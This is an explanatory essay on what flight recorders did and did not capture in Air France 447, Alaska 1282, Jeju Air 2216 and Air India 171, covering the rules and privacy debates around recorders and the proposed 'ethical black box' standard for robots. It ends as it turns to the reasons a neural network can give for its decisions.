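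Flight 447 had stalled so deeply that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, and the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, at almost the moment the captain walked in. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid and the warning started again. It restarted ten times after 02:11:45. A pilot judging by the warning could have concluded that pushing forward caused the stall and pulling back cured it. The BEA found that at least twice the pilot flying responded to the warning by pulling back, which made it stop.

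The same system had probably cut short two earlier warnings. Soon after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice for less than a second each time. Based on the angles recorded by the FDR, the first should have lasted about five seconds, followed by another of about two seconds. The BEA thought all three probes were blocked for some of that time. The computers would then have calculated a very low speed and raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack.

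### What the crew understood

The recorders established with unusual certainty what the pilots did. Investigators fed the stick and thrust inputs of the pilot flying into a simulation of the aircraft, and the simulated flight closely matched the recorded one until the stall. Turbulence had started a roll, but the climb came mainly from his inputs. Without his inputs, the simulated aircraft rolled slowly left and its altitude changed little. The investigators also recalculated how the control surfaces should have responded, and the recorded positions agreed. Unlike in the USAir 427 inquiry, there was little room to argue that a hidden fault had moved the controls.

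The BEA also checked whether the pilot could have pulled the stick back by accident while trying to level the wings. Marks on the wreckage of his seat showed that he had adjusted it suitably for his build. When he tested the controls before take-off in Rio, he had moved the stick sideways without pulling it back. The BEA ruled out an awkward seating position with reasonable certainty.

Why he kept pulling is much less certain, and he never told his colleague what he was trying to do. The false loss of 300 feet on his display may have prompted the first pull, and surprise may explain why it was so strong. The BEA listed several possible reasons why he continued. He may have been absorbed in stopping the roll, or he may have started the climb he had wanted to make before the autopilot disconnected. He may also have had too little attention left to make sense of what was happening.

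The BEA gave some weight to the idea that the pilot flying feared going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the continuous stall warning and again during the fall, when he said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn that excessive speed can cause vibration, and the aircraft was vibrating because of the stall. But when the warning started he set full thrust, which pilots were taught to do in a stall and which makes little sense if the aircraft is already too fast. The BEA concluded that he mixed responses to two opposite problems. This fits the recordings well, but it relies on inferring his intentions from a few sentences and lever movements.

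Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning. The pilots may not have noticed it, since the alarm for departing from the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it. The BEA cited experiments in which people under heavy workload favoured what they saw over what they heard. The pilots may also have heard the warning and dismissed it. Investigators could establish from the CVR that the warning sounded in the cockpit, but they could not tell whether the pilots had noticed it.

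The investigators asked whether another crew would have done the same. None of the crews in the 13 earlier cases carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Nine of them had a stall warning, and in a wider set of 17 incidents many crews thought the warning was inconsistent with what was happening. Crews therefore commonly failed to recognise the problem, but the long nose-up input was unusual. On a TAM flight in 2003, one of the earlier cases, both pilots also pulled up after the aircraft's probes iced over, but they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded.

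### The displays that nobody recorded

The FDR stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display and on a standby instrument between the pilots. It did not store the airspeed on the right-hand display, which belonged to the pilot flying, so investigators knew less about the airspeed shown to him than about the airspeed shown to his colleague.

The investigators recovered part of the missing speed data from maintenance messages and from the flight-management computers' messages about which speed sources they had rejected. The right-hand probe froze at about 02:10:04 and had cleared for good by 02:10:46. It had also cleared at least once in between, but the investigators could not tell when or for how long. They drew up two possible histories, with the longest and the shortest periods of icing, and could not say which was more likely. The second copilot had switched the right-hand display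 to another source just as the original one was about to recover. He was probably trying to help, but the switch meant that the pilot flying saw the wrong speed for longer.

The FDR also did not record the position of the flight director bars, which appear on each pilot's display and show where to point the aircraft. It stored only whether they were visible, so investigators recalculated their position, precisely for some periods and only within limits for others. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings disagreed and returned whenever two of them matched. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they returned in a mode calling for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow them and had trusted them over the warning. If so, the aircraft's own guidance was close to what he did, but no recorder could show where he was looking.

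The weather radar picture was also missing, which matters because other crews made wide detours around the storms that night. The turbulence stayed light, so the BEA inferred that the picture was probably not alarming. Investigators also could not tell whether the pilots had cleared any fault messages from the central screen, so they assumed the pilots had not when listing what it showed.

Investigators also had to rely partly on inference to judge the vibration in the cockpit, because the FDR measured acceleration near the aircraft's centre of gravity, not at the pilots' seats. Airbus flew an A330 in similar conditions, and its test pilots found the shaking strong enough to deter them at an angle of attack of about 10 degrees. Flight 447 reached that angle six seconds after the continuous warning began.

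### Recommendations and changes

The BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on finding recorders. It called for beacons that last 90 days on aircraft crossing the sea, an additional beacon whose lower-pitched sound would travel further, and a study of whether airliners should regularly transmit their position and other basic data. Regulators took up the first of these, and the FAA moved to 90-day beacons as a result.

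The BEA also recommended recording the flight displays on the right as well as the left, and the position of the flight director bars. It called for a camera showing the whole instrument panel, with strict rules on who could see the pictures, a proposal that pilots and investigators still dispute. A camera would have shown what speed was displayed to the pilot flying and where the bars were, but not whether he believed them.

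The BEA also asked regulators to review how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds and whether flight director bars should reappear automatically. For pilots, it recommended more practice in flying by hand at high altitude and recovering from stalls, and simulator exercises that surprise the crew. Neither copilot had practised a stall at high altitude. In training they had heard the stall warning at about 10,000 feet, when they expected it and had already rehearsed the response.

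Some changes came before anyone found the recorders. In August 2009 the European regulator ordered airlines with A330s and A340s to replace any Pitot probes of the model flight 447 had used. Air France gave its pilots extra simulator training on unreliable airspeed, and in 2010 Airbus revised its stall procedure so that lowering the nose came before adding power. The fault messages and earlier incidents justified new probes, but investigators needed the recorders to learn how the pilots had responded to the loss of airspeed readings.

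### The criminal case

The BEA's inquiry did not assign blame, but French prosecutors used the same recordings in a criminal case over the accident. In October 2022 the trial court played the cockpit audio behind closed doors.

That court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023, finding some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court reversed the decision and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reported. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. According to Airways, the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing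 sooner with known risks, including Pitot icing and inadequate pilot training.

The verdict can be reconciled with the BEA's report, which lists "inappropriate control inputs" among the events that led to the accident. The court was deciding whether the two companies were criminally liable, and a cause in a safety investigation does not imply fault.

The two courts disagreed over causation, which no recorder could have settled. The FDR shows that the pilot flying pulled back after the probes failed, but not whether he would have done so with better training. The 13 earlier incidents are better evidence on this point, and they give both sides some support, because the companies had warning that crews did not use the procedure, but all of those crews kept control. Newsday (2026) reported that both companies said they would appeal against the conviction.

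## Alaska 1282, Jeju Air 2216 and Air India 171: what the recorders left out

After three accidents more recent than Air France 447, investigators had the recorders within days but could not get everything they needed from them. The voice recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 recorded over the emergency before anyone switched it off. Both recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped four minutes before it crashed. The recording from Air India flight 171 runs to the end of the flight but does not establish who cut off the fuel to the engines or why.

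### Alaska Airlines 1282: overwritten after landing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The crew returned to Portland and landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

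The CVR was undamaged, but its recording began at 18:31, according to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). That was about an hour and 20 minutes after the plug came off and more than an hour after the aircraft landed. The recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, so someone would have had to stop it by about 19:10 to save the sound of the plug coming off. The start time implies that it was still running at about 20:30.

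Alaska's manual told pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure. This crew did not, and the recorder had overwritten the audio of the flight by the time mechanics arrived to do it. Pilots who have just landed an aircraft with a hole in its side could easily forget a circuit breaker. Alaska has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers responsible for it too, which the NTSB thought would probably have saved the recording.

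Even without the CVR, investigators found out why the plug came off. Four bolts that should have stopped it sliding upwards were missing. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug moved, and a photograph taken at Boeing's factory showed the plug closed without the bolts. Workers there had opened the plug to reach some rivets, and nobody had filled in the form that would have prompted an inspection afterwards. None of the door team on duty said they knew who had opened it.

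While the pilots were wearing oxygen masks, the captain and a flight attendant tried several times to speak over the interphone and could not. Because the cockpit audio was lost, the NTSB could not tell whether anything besides the noise was to blame, so it did not know whether to recommend better equipment, procedures or training.

This loss was minor compared with an unexplained crash, but such losses are common. The NTSB listed 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten voice recordings. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. After one in Austin, Texas, in February 2023, both aircraft kept operating and recorded over the event. The NTSB had asked the FAA in 2002 to make airlines switch off the recorder after such events, but the FAA issued advice instead. In 2025 the NTSB asked for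 a requirement that would also cover staff on the ground.

### From two hours to 25

A longer recording loop reduces the reliance on someone remembering to pull the circuit breaker before the audio is overwritten. In 2016 ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard for large commercial aircraft built after 1 January 2021, and the FAA notes that European rules use the same date and weight limit. Boeing built the Alaska aircraft in 2023, so a European airline buying the same model that year would have needed a recorder capable of keeping the whole flight.

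The United States moved later. The FAA proposed a 25-hour rule in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident, but Congress acted before the agency had finished. A law of May 2024 set the dates for airliners, and the FAA's final rule of February 2026 added smaller aircraft. The current US deadlines are in FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice it sent to operators in August 2026:

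| Rules | Aircraft that must have a 25-hour recorder | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO and European Union | Over 27,000 kg, built after 1 January 2021 | When new |
| United States | Airline aircraft, and airliner types with 30 or more seats, built from 16 May 2025 | When new |
| United States | Others of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats, built from 2 February 2027 | When new |
| United States | Others under 27,000 kg, built from 2 February 2029 | When new |
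| United States | Existing airline aircraft, and existing airliner types with 30 or more seats | 16 May 2030 |

The two middle US groups include only aircraft that already have to carry a CVR. ICAO's standard applies only to commercial transport.

The main dispute was over existing aircraft. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour model on a new aircraft, but the operator of an existing one has to buy a whole new recorder, which the FAA priced at about $25,000. For the 23,273 aircraft the FAA counted, that came to $582 million, excluding any difficulties with installation. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, and L3Harris, which makes recorders, counted 8,243. At the FAA's price, new recorders for those fleets would cost about $338 million and $206 million. L3Harris would profit from the work, but the NTSB, which would not, also thought the FAA's estimate was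 too high.

The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, partly because Congress had already passed a law covering most airliners. That requirement applies without a further FAA rule. The Alaska aircraft has until 2030 to comply, so it could legally keep a two-hour recorder for more than six years after the accident.

### Jeju Air 2216: four minutes without a recording

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, slid off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The embankment held the localizer, a row of antennas that helps pilots line up with the runway. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board.

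South Korea's investigators published a preliminary report in January 2025 with this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:57:50 | Controller warns the crew about birds |
| 08:58:11 | Pilots talk about birds below them |
| 08:58:50 | Both recorders stop, with the aircraft at about 500 feet |
| 08:58:56 | Crew declares an emergency |
| 09:02:57 | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The recordings therefore lack the last four minutes and seven seconds. In that time the crew turned back and landed from the opposite direction with the wheels up. Investigators found feathers and blood from Baikal teal, a small duck, in both engines. They also had the radio calls, video of the landing and the wreckage, but the only survivors were two cabin crew at the back of the aircraft, who could not have seen what the pilots did.

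A flight recorder normally runs on the aircraft's electricity. On a 737, each engine drives a generator, and if one generator fails, the other can supply both sides of the aircraft. A small extra engine in the tail, the auxiliary power unit, can drive a third, but the crew may have to start it first. If no generator is working, a battery supplies only the equipment the pilots need most, such as basic instruments and a radio, but not the recorders. This would explain how the crew could still make a radio call six seconds after the recorders stopped. The aircraft also stopped broadcasting its position at about the same time as the recorders stopped, which suggests a wider loss of power rather than two faulty recorders.

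The loss of power from both generators is harder to explain, because birds can damage an engine without stopping it. In July 2025 the investigators were about to announce that the crew had shut down the left engine, although the right was more badly damaged. They cancelled the briefing after bereaved families and pilots' groups objected. Even if the surviving recording explains that choice of engine, it cannot show whether the pilots later noticed a mistake, whether they tried to restart an engine, or why they landed without lowering the wheels.

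Regulators had known about this weakness for years. In 1998, a fire on Swissair flight 111 disabled both recorders about six minutes before the plane crashed off Nova Scotia. The US later required a ten-minute backup power supply, but only on aircraft built from April 2010, and Boeing built the Jeju aircraft in 2009. According to the FAA, some newer recorders have a built-in battery, so they can keep recording after the aircraft's electrical system fails.

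Ten minutes of backup power would have covered the whole gap at Muan. Investigators would probably have heard the pilots discussing the engines and choosing a runway, along with any alarms and perhaps the sounds of levers and switches. But the US requirement covers only the CVR and the microphone that picks up sound from the whole cockpit. The FDR would need more than its own battery, because the sensors and the unit that collects their readings also need power. If a pilot had said that he was shutting down the right engine, investigators would still have had to examine the wreckage to find out which engine he shut down.

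The Jeju Air recorders lost power before the crash at Muan, so a longer recording loop would not have captured the missing minutes. In Portland, the Alaska recorder was left running and overwrote its audio of the accident, which a backup battery would not have prevented. The US law that requires 25-hour recorders on existing airliners does not require backup power, so an airline could meet the 2030 deadline and still lose the end of a flight like Jeju Air's.

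Police are also conducting a criminal inquiry into the crash. By 11 August 2026 they had booked 74 people on suspicion of offences including causing death by professional negligence, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Police special unit searches transport ministry for a third time* (2026). Later that month police asked for the indictment of seven transport ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026).

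### Air India 171: the switches and the question

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed 32 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026). India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. Each of the 787's two recorders stores flight data and cockpit sound, and the forward one has a backup power supply. Although both engines lost power soon after take-off, investigators recovered the data and sound from the whole flight.

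The report centres on two fuel control switches, one for each engine, just below the thrust levers. Each switch lets fuel flow to its engine in the "run" position and stops it in the "cutoff" position. A pilot has to lift the switch over a metal stop to move it, which guards against accidental movement. Pilots normally use the switches on the ground to start and shut down the engines, but may also use them in flight if an engine fails or catches fire.

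| Seconds after lift-off | What the recorder stored |
|---|---|
| About 3 | Engine 1's switch goes from run to cutoff, and engine 2's follows about a second later |
| 8 | Both engines are turning more slowly than at idle |
| 13 | Engine 1's switch returns to run |
| 17 | Engine 2's switch returns to run |
| 26 | A pilot makes a mayday call |
| 32 | Recording ends |

Both engines relit, and one had begun to regain speed, but the aircraft was too low to recover. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The AAIB paraphrased this exchange without quoting it or identifying the speakers. Each pilot's microphone normally has its own channel, so the investigators probably know who said what.

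The switch data record an electrical signal and don't show what caused it. The recorder stores "cutoff" whether a hand moves the switch, the switch slips past a worn stop, or a wiring fault produces the same signal while the switch stays still. Similarly, a graph of pedal position on USAir 427 could not have shown whether a pilot's foot or a reversed rudder moved the pedals.

The voice recording is also weaker evidence than it first appears. How far a denial should change an investigator's mind depends on the ratio

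*P*(denial | he moved the switches) / *P*(denial | he did not)

where *P* is the probability of hearing a denial in each case. A pilot who had not touched the switches would almost certainly deny it. So would one who had moved them without realising, and one who had moved them on purpose might well do the same. The ratio is therefore not far from 1, and the denial tells investigators little. The question is slightly more useful, since the pilot who asked it believed that someone had cut off the fuel. But he may have seen his colleague's hand, or only the position of the switches, or only a warning that the engines were failing. He could also have moved the switches himself.

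Four explanations are therefore compatible with both recordings:

| Explanation | What it requires | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot moved the switches on purpose | A false denial or a misleading question | Video, the pilots' health and circumstances |
| A pilot moved them by mistake | A pilot who did not notice doing it, twice | Video, simulator tests of similar slips |
| The switches slipped | Two failed stops within about a second | The locking parts of the switches |
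| An electrical fault changed the signals | A fault that affected both engines and then cleared | Wiring, the control module, any clicks on the CVR |

The timing seems more consistent with someone moving the fuel switches by hand than with a mechanical fault. A person could easily move one switch and then the other in about a second, while two worn stops would be unlikely to fail so close together. The argument for a failed stop rested mainly on a 2018 FAA bulletin, which warned that the locking feature might be disengaged on some Boeing switches of similar design. The bulletin was advisory, and Air India had not carried out the inspections it suggested.

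Later tests have weakened that explanation. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). The whole thrust control module, which houses the switches, was still being examined in Seattle (IANS, *Air India Crash*, 2026). GE Aerospace had already sent investigators its analysis of the engines (Free Press Journal, *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB*). If all these tests rule out a fault, a pilot must have moved the switches, but the tests could not show whether the pilot did so by mistake or on purpose.

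The brief paraphrase has left room for speculation. Soon after the preliminary report came out, newspapers cited unnamed officials on which pilot had asked the question, and some commentators treated the matter as settled. In June 2026 the AAIB repeated that its report had presented only early facts and had not assigned blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026).

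### The argument over cockpit video

Investigators wanted cameras in airliner cockpits long before the Air India crash. The NTSB first recommended them for large aircraft in 2000, and the BEA did so after Air France 447, whose FDR had not stored everything on the pilots' displays. Both agencies wanted images of what the crew saw and did, which investigators otherwise have to infer from instruments and sounds. After the Air India crash, Willie Walsh, head of the airline trade association IATA, said video might well have helped the investigators.

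The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in the United States, opposes cockpit cameras. It argues that current recorders give investigators enough to find the cause of an accident, and that the money would be better spent on recording more and better data. Pilots also fear that employers will use the video to monitor them, that viewers will misread gestures out of context, and that pictures of a crew's last moments will leak and distress their families.

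The union's preference for data is reasonable in some cases. A force sensor on the pedals would have helped the investigators of USAir 427 more than a camera, which might have shown a foot on a pedal but not how hard it was pressing. The union's argument is much weaker for Air India 171, because the recorder already stored the relevant parameter. A second sensor could have confirmed that the switches physically moved, but it could not have shown who moved them, if anyone did. A camera pointed at the controls between the pilots probably could have shown this. It might also have shown whether the movement was hesitant or fumbled, which would be some evidence about intention, though not proof.

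Such a camera would not need to show the pilots' faces, because ICAO's guidance allows cameras that cover the general cockpit area to leave out the heads and shoulders of seated crew. A narrower type shows only instruments and controls. For large aircraft designs submitted for approval from 2023, ICAO also calls for a record of the displays and of how the crew operates switches and selectors. That provision would reach few aircraft for many years because it applies only to new designs. US rules do not require cockpit cameras.

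Restricting the camera's view addresses much of the privacy objection, but not the objection about misuse. An airline could still use pictures of a pilot's hands to discipline him for skipping a checklist step. Pilots already make the same complaint about voice recordings.

### Who may hear the recordings

When the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns, including several pilots' unions. The Teamsters union, which represents some pilots, argued that crews might stop speaking openly if they thought an employer could misinterpret what they said. That could make flying less safe, because two-pilot crews catch mistakes partly by questioning each other. The Independent Pilots Association, which represents pilots at the cargo airline UPS, said that other countries use recordings to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to Annex 13. A French criminal court did play the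 cockpit audio in the trial over Air France 447, but the defendants were two companies, not pilots.

Some commenters also objected that a 25-hour recording would include flights unrelated to the accident. If an aircraft is powered for three hours per flight, including time at the gate, a two-hour recorder never holds a complete flight, while a 25-hour recorder holds eight. Investigators studying the last flight could then hear several other crews.

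The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use CVR recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, however long the recordings are. It said it knew of no case in which it had misused a recording or given one to anyone unauthorised. US law also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit sound or video to the public, although the agency publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. A court can order disclosure in a lawsuit only if the judge finds that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The court must then restrict who may use the recording. Congress included video in these protections even though airliners were not required to carry cameras.

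These protections address pilots' fear of regulators and journalists fairly well, but not their fear of employers. The FAA said it has no authority over what owners do with a recorder's contents once it returns the recorder to them, and it told pilots to raise the matter with the airlines. That answer is unlikely to reassure a pilot whose airline owns the recorder. Unions could seek limits in their contracts, and Congress could impose them on every airline. For safety investigations, though, the FAA's case for the longer loop seems stronger than the objections, because the NTSB has often lost recordings and the legal protection depends little on their length.

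The father of Captain Sumeet Sabharwal, who commanded flight 171, has joined an NGO and a law student in asking India's Supreme Court for an independent, court-supervised investigation, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The AAIB told the court that an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevents it from giving the cockpit recordings to any outside committee or to the public, The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reported. That prohibition is stricter than ICAO's test, which weighs the benefit of release against the likely harm.

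The AAIB has good reason to keep the audio from the public, but withholding it from a committee bound to secrecy is harder to defend. The AAIB has already made part of the recording public by paraphrasing two sentences, and the dead pilots' families cannot check the paraphrase or hear what came before and after it. A judge could listen to the recording in private, as US law allows, and decide whether the paraphrase is fair.

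The government told the court in July that investigators had carried out four simulation tests that one petitioner had asked for. It also promised a draft of the final report in a sealed cover in early October. On 18 November 2026 it said the investigation was nearly complete and opposed a separate one, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). It asked for another two to three weeks, as Mehta reported in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. The petitioners' lawyer pointed out that the final report was still not public, according to Mohanty's *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (2026).

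## The ethical black box: the proposal and its draft standard

Someone investigating a robot accident may find no recorder to examine. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an FDR. This recorder, which they called an ethical black box (EBB), would continuously store data from the system's sensors and "relevant internal status data".

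### The case for a recorder

The argument starts from the claim that serious robot accidents are inevitable. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a machine ethics paper that took up the proposal, reasons that any system working in the real world will eventually meet a situation in which it malfunctions. The claim is hard to dispute once robots are common. If people buy half a million home robots, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of seriously injuring someone, about five people will be seriously injured every year.

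Winfield (2017), in *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, a blog post about the paper, called it "impossible" to investigate such accidents properly without a recorder. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he wrote "more or less impossible", which is closer to the truth. Investigators traced the Comet crashes to metal fatigue without a recorder, and the NTSB worked out from bolt holes and a photograph why the Alaska Airlines door plug came off. Those causes left physical traces, but if a robot's controller mistakes a collapsed woman for a sleeping one, its motors and wiring look the same afterwards as if it had classified her correctly.

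The last claim is that the public will not trust robots whose accidents nobody can explain. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, argued that people trust airliners partly because investigators examine every crash thoroughly and publicly. They warned that the public might otherwise reject robots, as it rejected genetically modified food in Europe in the 1990s. They also cited European surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014.

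This is the weakest part of the case, because the surveys measured general attitudes rather than the effect of recorders. In 2014, 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them favourably, compared with 60% of those without, so familiarity may matter more than any inquiry. A recorder could also reduce trust if people dislike living with a machine that stores pictures of them. But the proposal does not depend on gaining public trust, because engineers could use the records to prevent further accidents even if the public never heard about them.

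### Why it is called ethical

The researchers called the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots (robots that interact with people) without one, according to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The recorder itself makes no ethical judgments. "Black box" is also slightly confusing, because in AI the phrase usually means a system whose workings nobody can follow, which is the problem the recorder is supposed to reduce.

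Some researchers want to give robots an "ethical governor", a module that predicts the consequences of possible actions and changes what the robot does according to a set of ethical rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* proposes that the EBB store the governor's internal states from the moments before an accident.

Suppose a robot carrying hot tea scalds a woman as she gets up from her chair. Its governor had compared two actions, driving on and waiting. Engineers need the log to tell which of two failures caused the accident. If the governor predicted no collision, they need to improve its predictions. If it predicted the collision but ranked a late delivery as worse than a burn, they need to change its rules.

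*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* says such a log would show investigators "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for an ethical governor that applies written rules to a few options, as long as the log includes the options it rejected. Winfield and Jirotka wrote more cautiously a year later that an EBB would make the reason much easier to find but would not guarantee finding it. They also described ethical governors as a subject of basic research, so few robots would have had governor states to record.

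### The draft standard of 2022

Winfield and Jirotka developed the idea in RoboTIPS, a five-year project funded by a British research council. The project built recorders for two research robots, the small, two-wheeled e-puck and the MIRO. In May 2022 it published a draft open standard for social robots, free for anyone to read and use. Winfield announced the draft in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), which lists four purposes: helping investigators, helping designers find faults and improve their robots, letting robots explain themselves to users, and making recorders easy to share between different robots. He called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

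Data flow one way, from the robot's controller to the recorder. Winfield set this rule in 2021 so that the recorder could not interfere with the robot. A recorder that could steer a robot would be a new hazard, as would a flight data recorder that could move an aircraft's rudder.

A log contains three types of record. A metadata record identifies the robot and who is responsible for it. A second record describes the log itself, including the times of the first and last entries. The rest are robot data records, which hold the measurements and decisions. The recorder adds these until the memory is full, then overwrites the oldest, as a flight recorder does. The times in the second record show where the log starts and ends, which technicians had to work out with Air France 447's voice recorder.

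These are the main fields a robot data record can contain:

| Field | What it stores |
|---|---|
| actV | The state of a motor or other actuator |
| tchS, irSe | Readings from touch and infrared sensors |
| camF | A still picture from a camera |
| micI | A sound clip from a microphone |
| txtC | A command from the user, typed or converted from speech |
| txtR | The robot's reply |
| decC | A code for the robot's next action, with an optional reason |
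| batL, wifi | Battery level; network connection and signal strength |

Designers choose the fields that suit their robot and how often to record each. By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and might store a picture every ten seconds. It stores commands and replies when they happen. For a spoken command, the text field contains the robot's transcript. If the robot transcribes "help me up" incorrectly, investigators can discover the mistake only if the recorder also kept the sound.

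### A record from a care robot

Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, used a version of Winfield's story about the elderly woman whose neighbour finds her collapsed. In this version, doctors also find bruises on her legs, consistent with the robot running into them. Using the draft's field names, one record from that afternoon could look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
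|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2026:11:03 | Date |
| ebbT | 14:32:08:000 | Time |
| batL | 180 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:102.10 | Left wheel, driving forwards |
| actV | 002:102.10 | Right wheel, driving forwards |
| tchS | 01:640 | Front bumper pressed |
| decC | 0012:user asleep | Decision 12, continue patrol, and the reason |
| wifi | 1:71 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | 5D20A7F1 | Checksum |

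If a picture from three seconds earlier clearly shows her on the floor, investigators can explain the missing call fairly well. The camera had her in view and the robot was online, but the controller classed her as asleep and did not try to call. Investigators would still need the manufacturer's list of codes, because the draft lets each manufacturer or operator define what "decision 12" means.

Investigators would find it harder to establish whether the robot knocked her down. If a bump lasts half a second and the recorder reads the bumper every two seconds, it has only a one in four chance of recording the bump. The pictures are even further apart, so a fall lasting one second has about a one in ten chance of appearing in any of them. Investigators might have a picture of her standing, a picture of her lying down, and a bumper reading from after the fall. Designers could reduce this problem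 by storing every contact as an event, as the draft already does for the user's commands.

### A day of pictures

The draft's sample log includes a picture of 307,200 bytes, which is one byte for each pixel of a 640 by 480 image. At one picture every ten seconds, a robot takes 8,640 a day:

8,640 × 307,200 bytes ≈ 2.65 GB

The draft specifies storing each picture as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte, so the pictures take up about 5.3 GB a day. A 64 GB memory card would hold 12 days of pictures. Pictures in the draft's compressed format are often under 100,000 bytes, and at that size they would need at most about 1.7 GB a day.

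The other data take up far less room than the pictures. If a record without a picture takes 300 characters, a day of records at two-second intervals comes to about 13 MB. A single full-size picture takes up as much room as more than an hour of these records, so a designer short of memory has a strong reason to drop the pictures first.

Memory is cheap enough for most home robots to have a long recording loop. A short loop would repeat the problem of the cockpit voice recorder, which can overwrite the audio of an incident before anyone retrieves it. With 1 GB of memory and full-size pictures, the loop lasts four and a half hours. If the woman falls after breakfast and the neighbour calls in the afternoon, the wandering robot has already recorded over the fall.

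### Weak points in the design

Some of the draft's faults are easy to fix. Its sample record gives a Wi-Fi signal strength of 255, although the format allows only two digits for it, and one entry in the sample log is out of time order. A program written strictly to the format would reject the example. Such mistakes are common in first drafts, and Winfield asked for comments on this one.

The option to leave out the reason for a decision is a more serious problem. A manufacturer could log "continue patrol" without a reason and still follow the format. If the reason were missing from the sample record above, investigators would know that the robot did not call for help, which the neighbour could have told them, but they would not know that it had classed the woman as asleep. Making the field compulsory might not help, because a designer could fill it with something as vague as "normal operation".

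The checksum at the end of each record protects against accidental changes to the data but not deliberate ones. It is a number calculated from the rest of the record. Anyone reading the record repeats the calculation, and a different result means the data have changed. If the checksum were the sum of the digits, the time 14:32 would give 10, and a damaged copy reading 14:37 would give 15. The draft's checksum has eight hexadecimal digits, so random damage should go unnoticed only about once in 4.3 billion cases.

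Someone who changes "user asleep" to "user fallen, calling for help" in the log can calculate a new checksum to match, so investigators could not detect a deliberate change. This matters more for a home robot than for an airliner, because the robot's manufacturer may be both the only party able to read the memory and the one facing a lawsuit. Cryptographic methods can solve much of this problem.

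The draft also allows the EBB to be a software module instead of a separate device. A software module is cheap, and a designer could add it to an existing robot. But if the module runs on the robot's computer, a crash or power failure that stops the controller also stops the recorder, as the Jeju Air recorders stopped when the aircraft lost power.

Finally, two of the draft's aims conflict. One of its stated purposes is to let a robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?" from its own log. To do so, the robot has to read from the recorder, which breaks the one-way rule, as the draft notes. A fault in the recorder could then affect the robot, for example by making it wait for data that never arrive. The simplest solution is probably for the controller to keep a separate short copy of its recent decisions to answer questions from. The recorder would then stay isolated, and the robot's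 answers would be no less accurate.

### What a neural network can give as a reason

In a robot that follows written rules, the reason field is fairly straightforward. Winfield's example from 2021 is a wheeled robot that logs a 40-degree left turn with the reason "avoid obstacle right". A programmer wrote a rule that turns the robot left when its right-hand sensors detect something, and attached those words to the rule. Unless the programmer made a mistake, the words describe why the robot turned.

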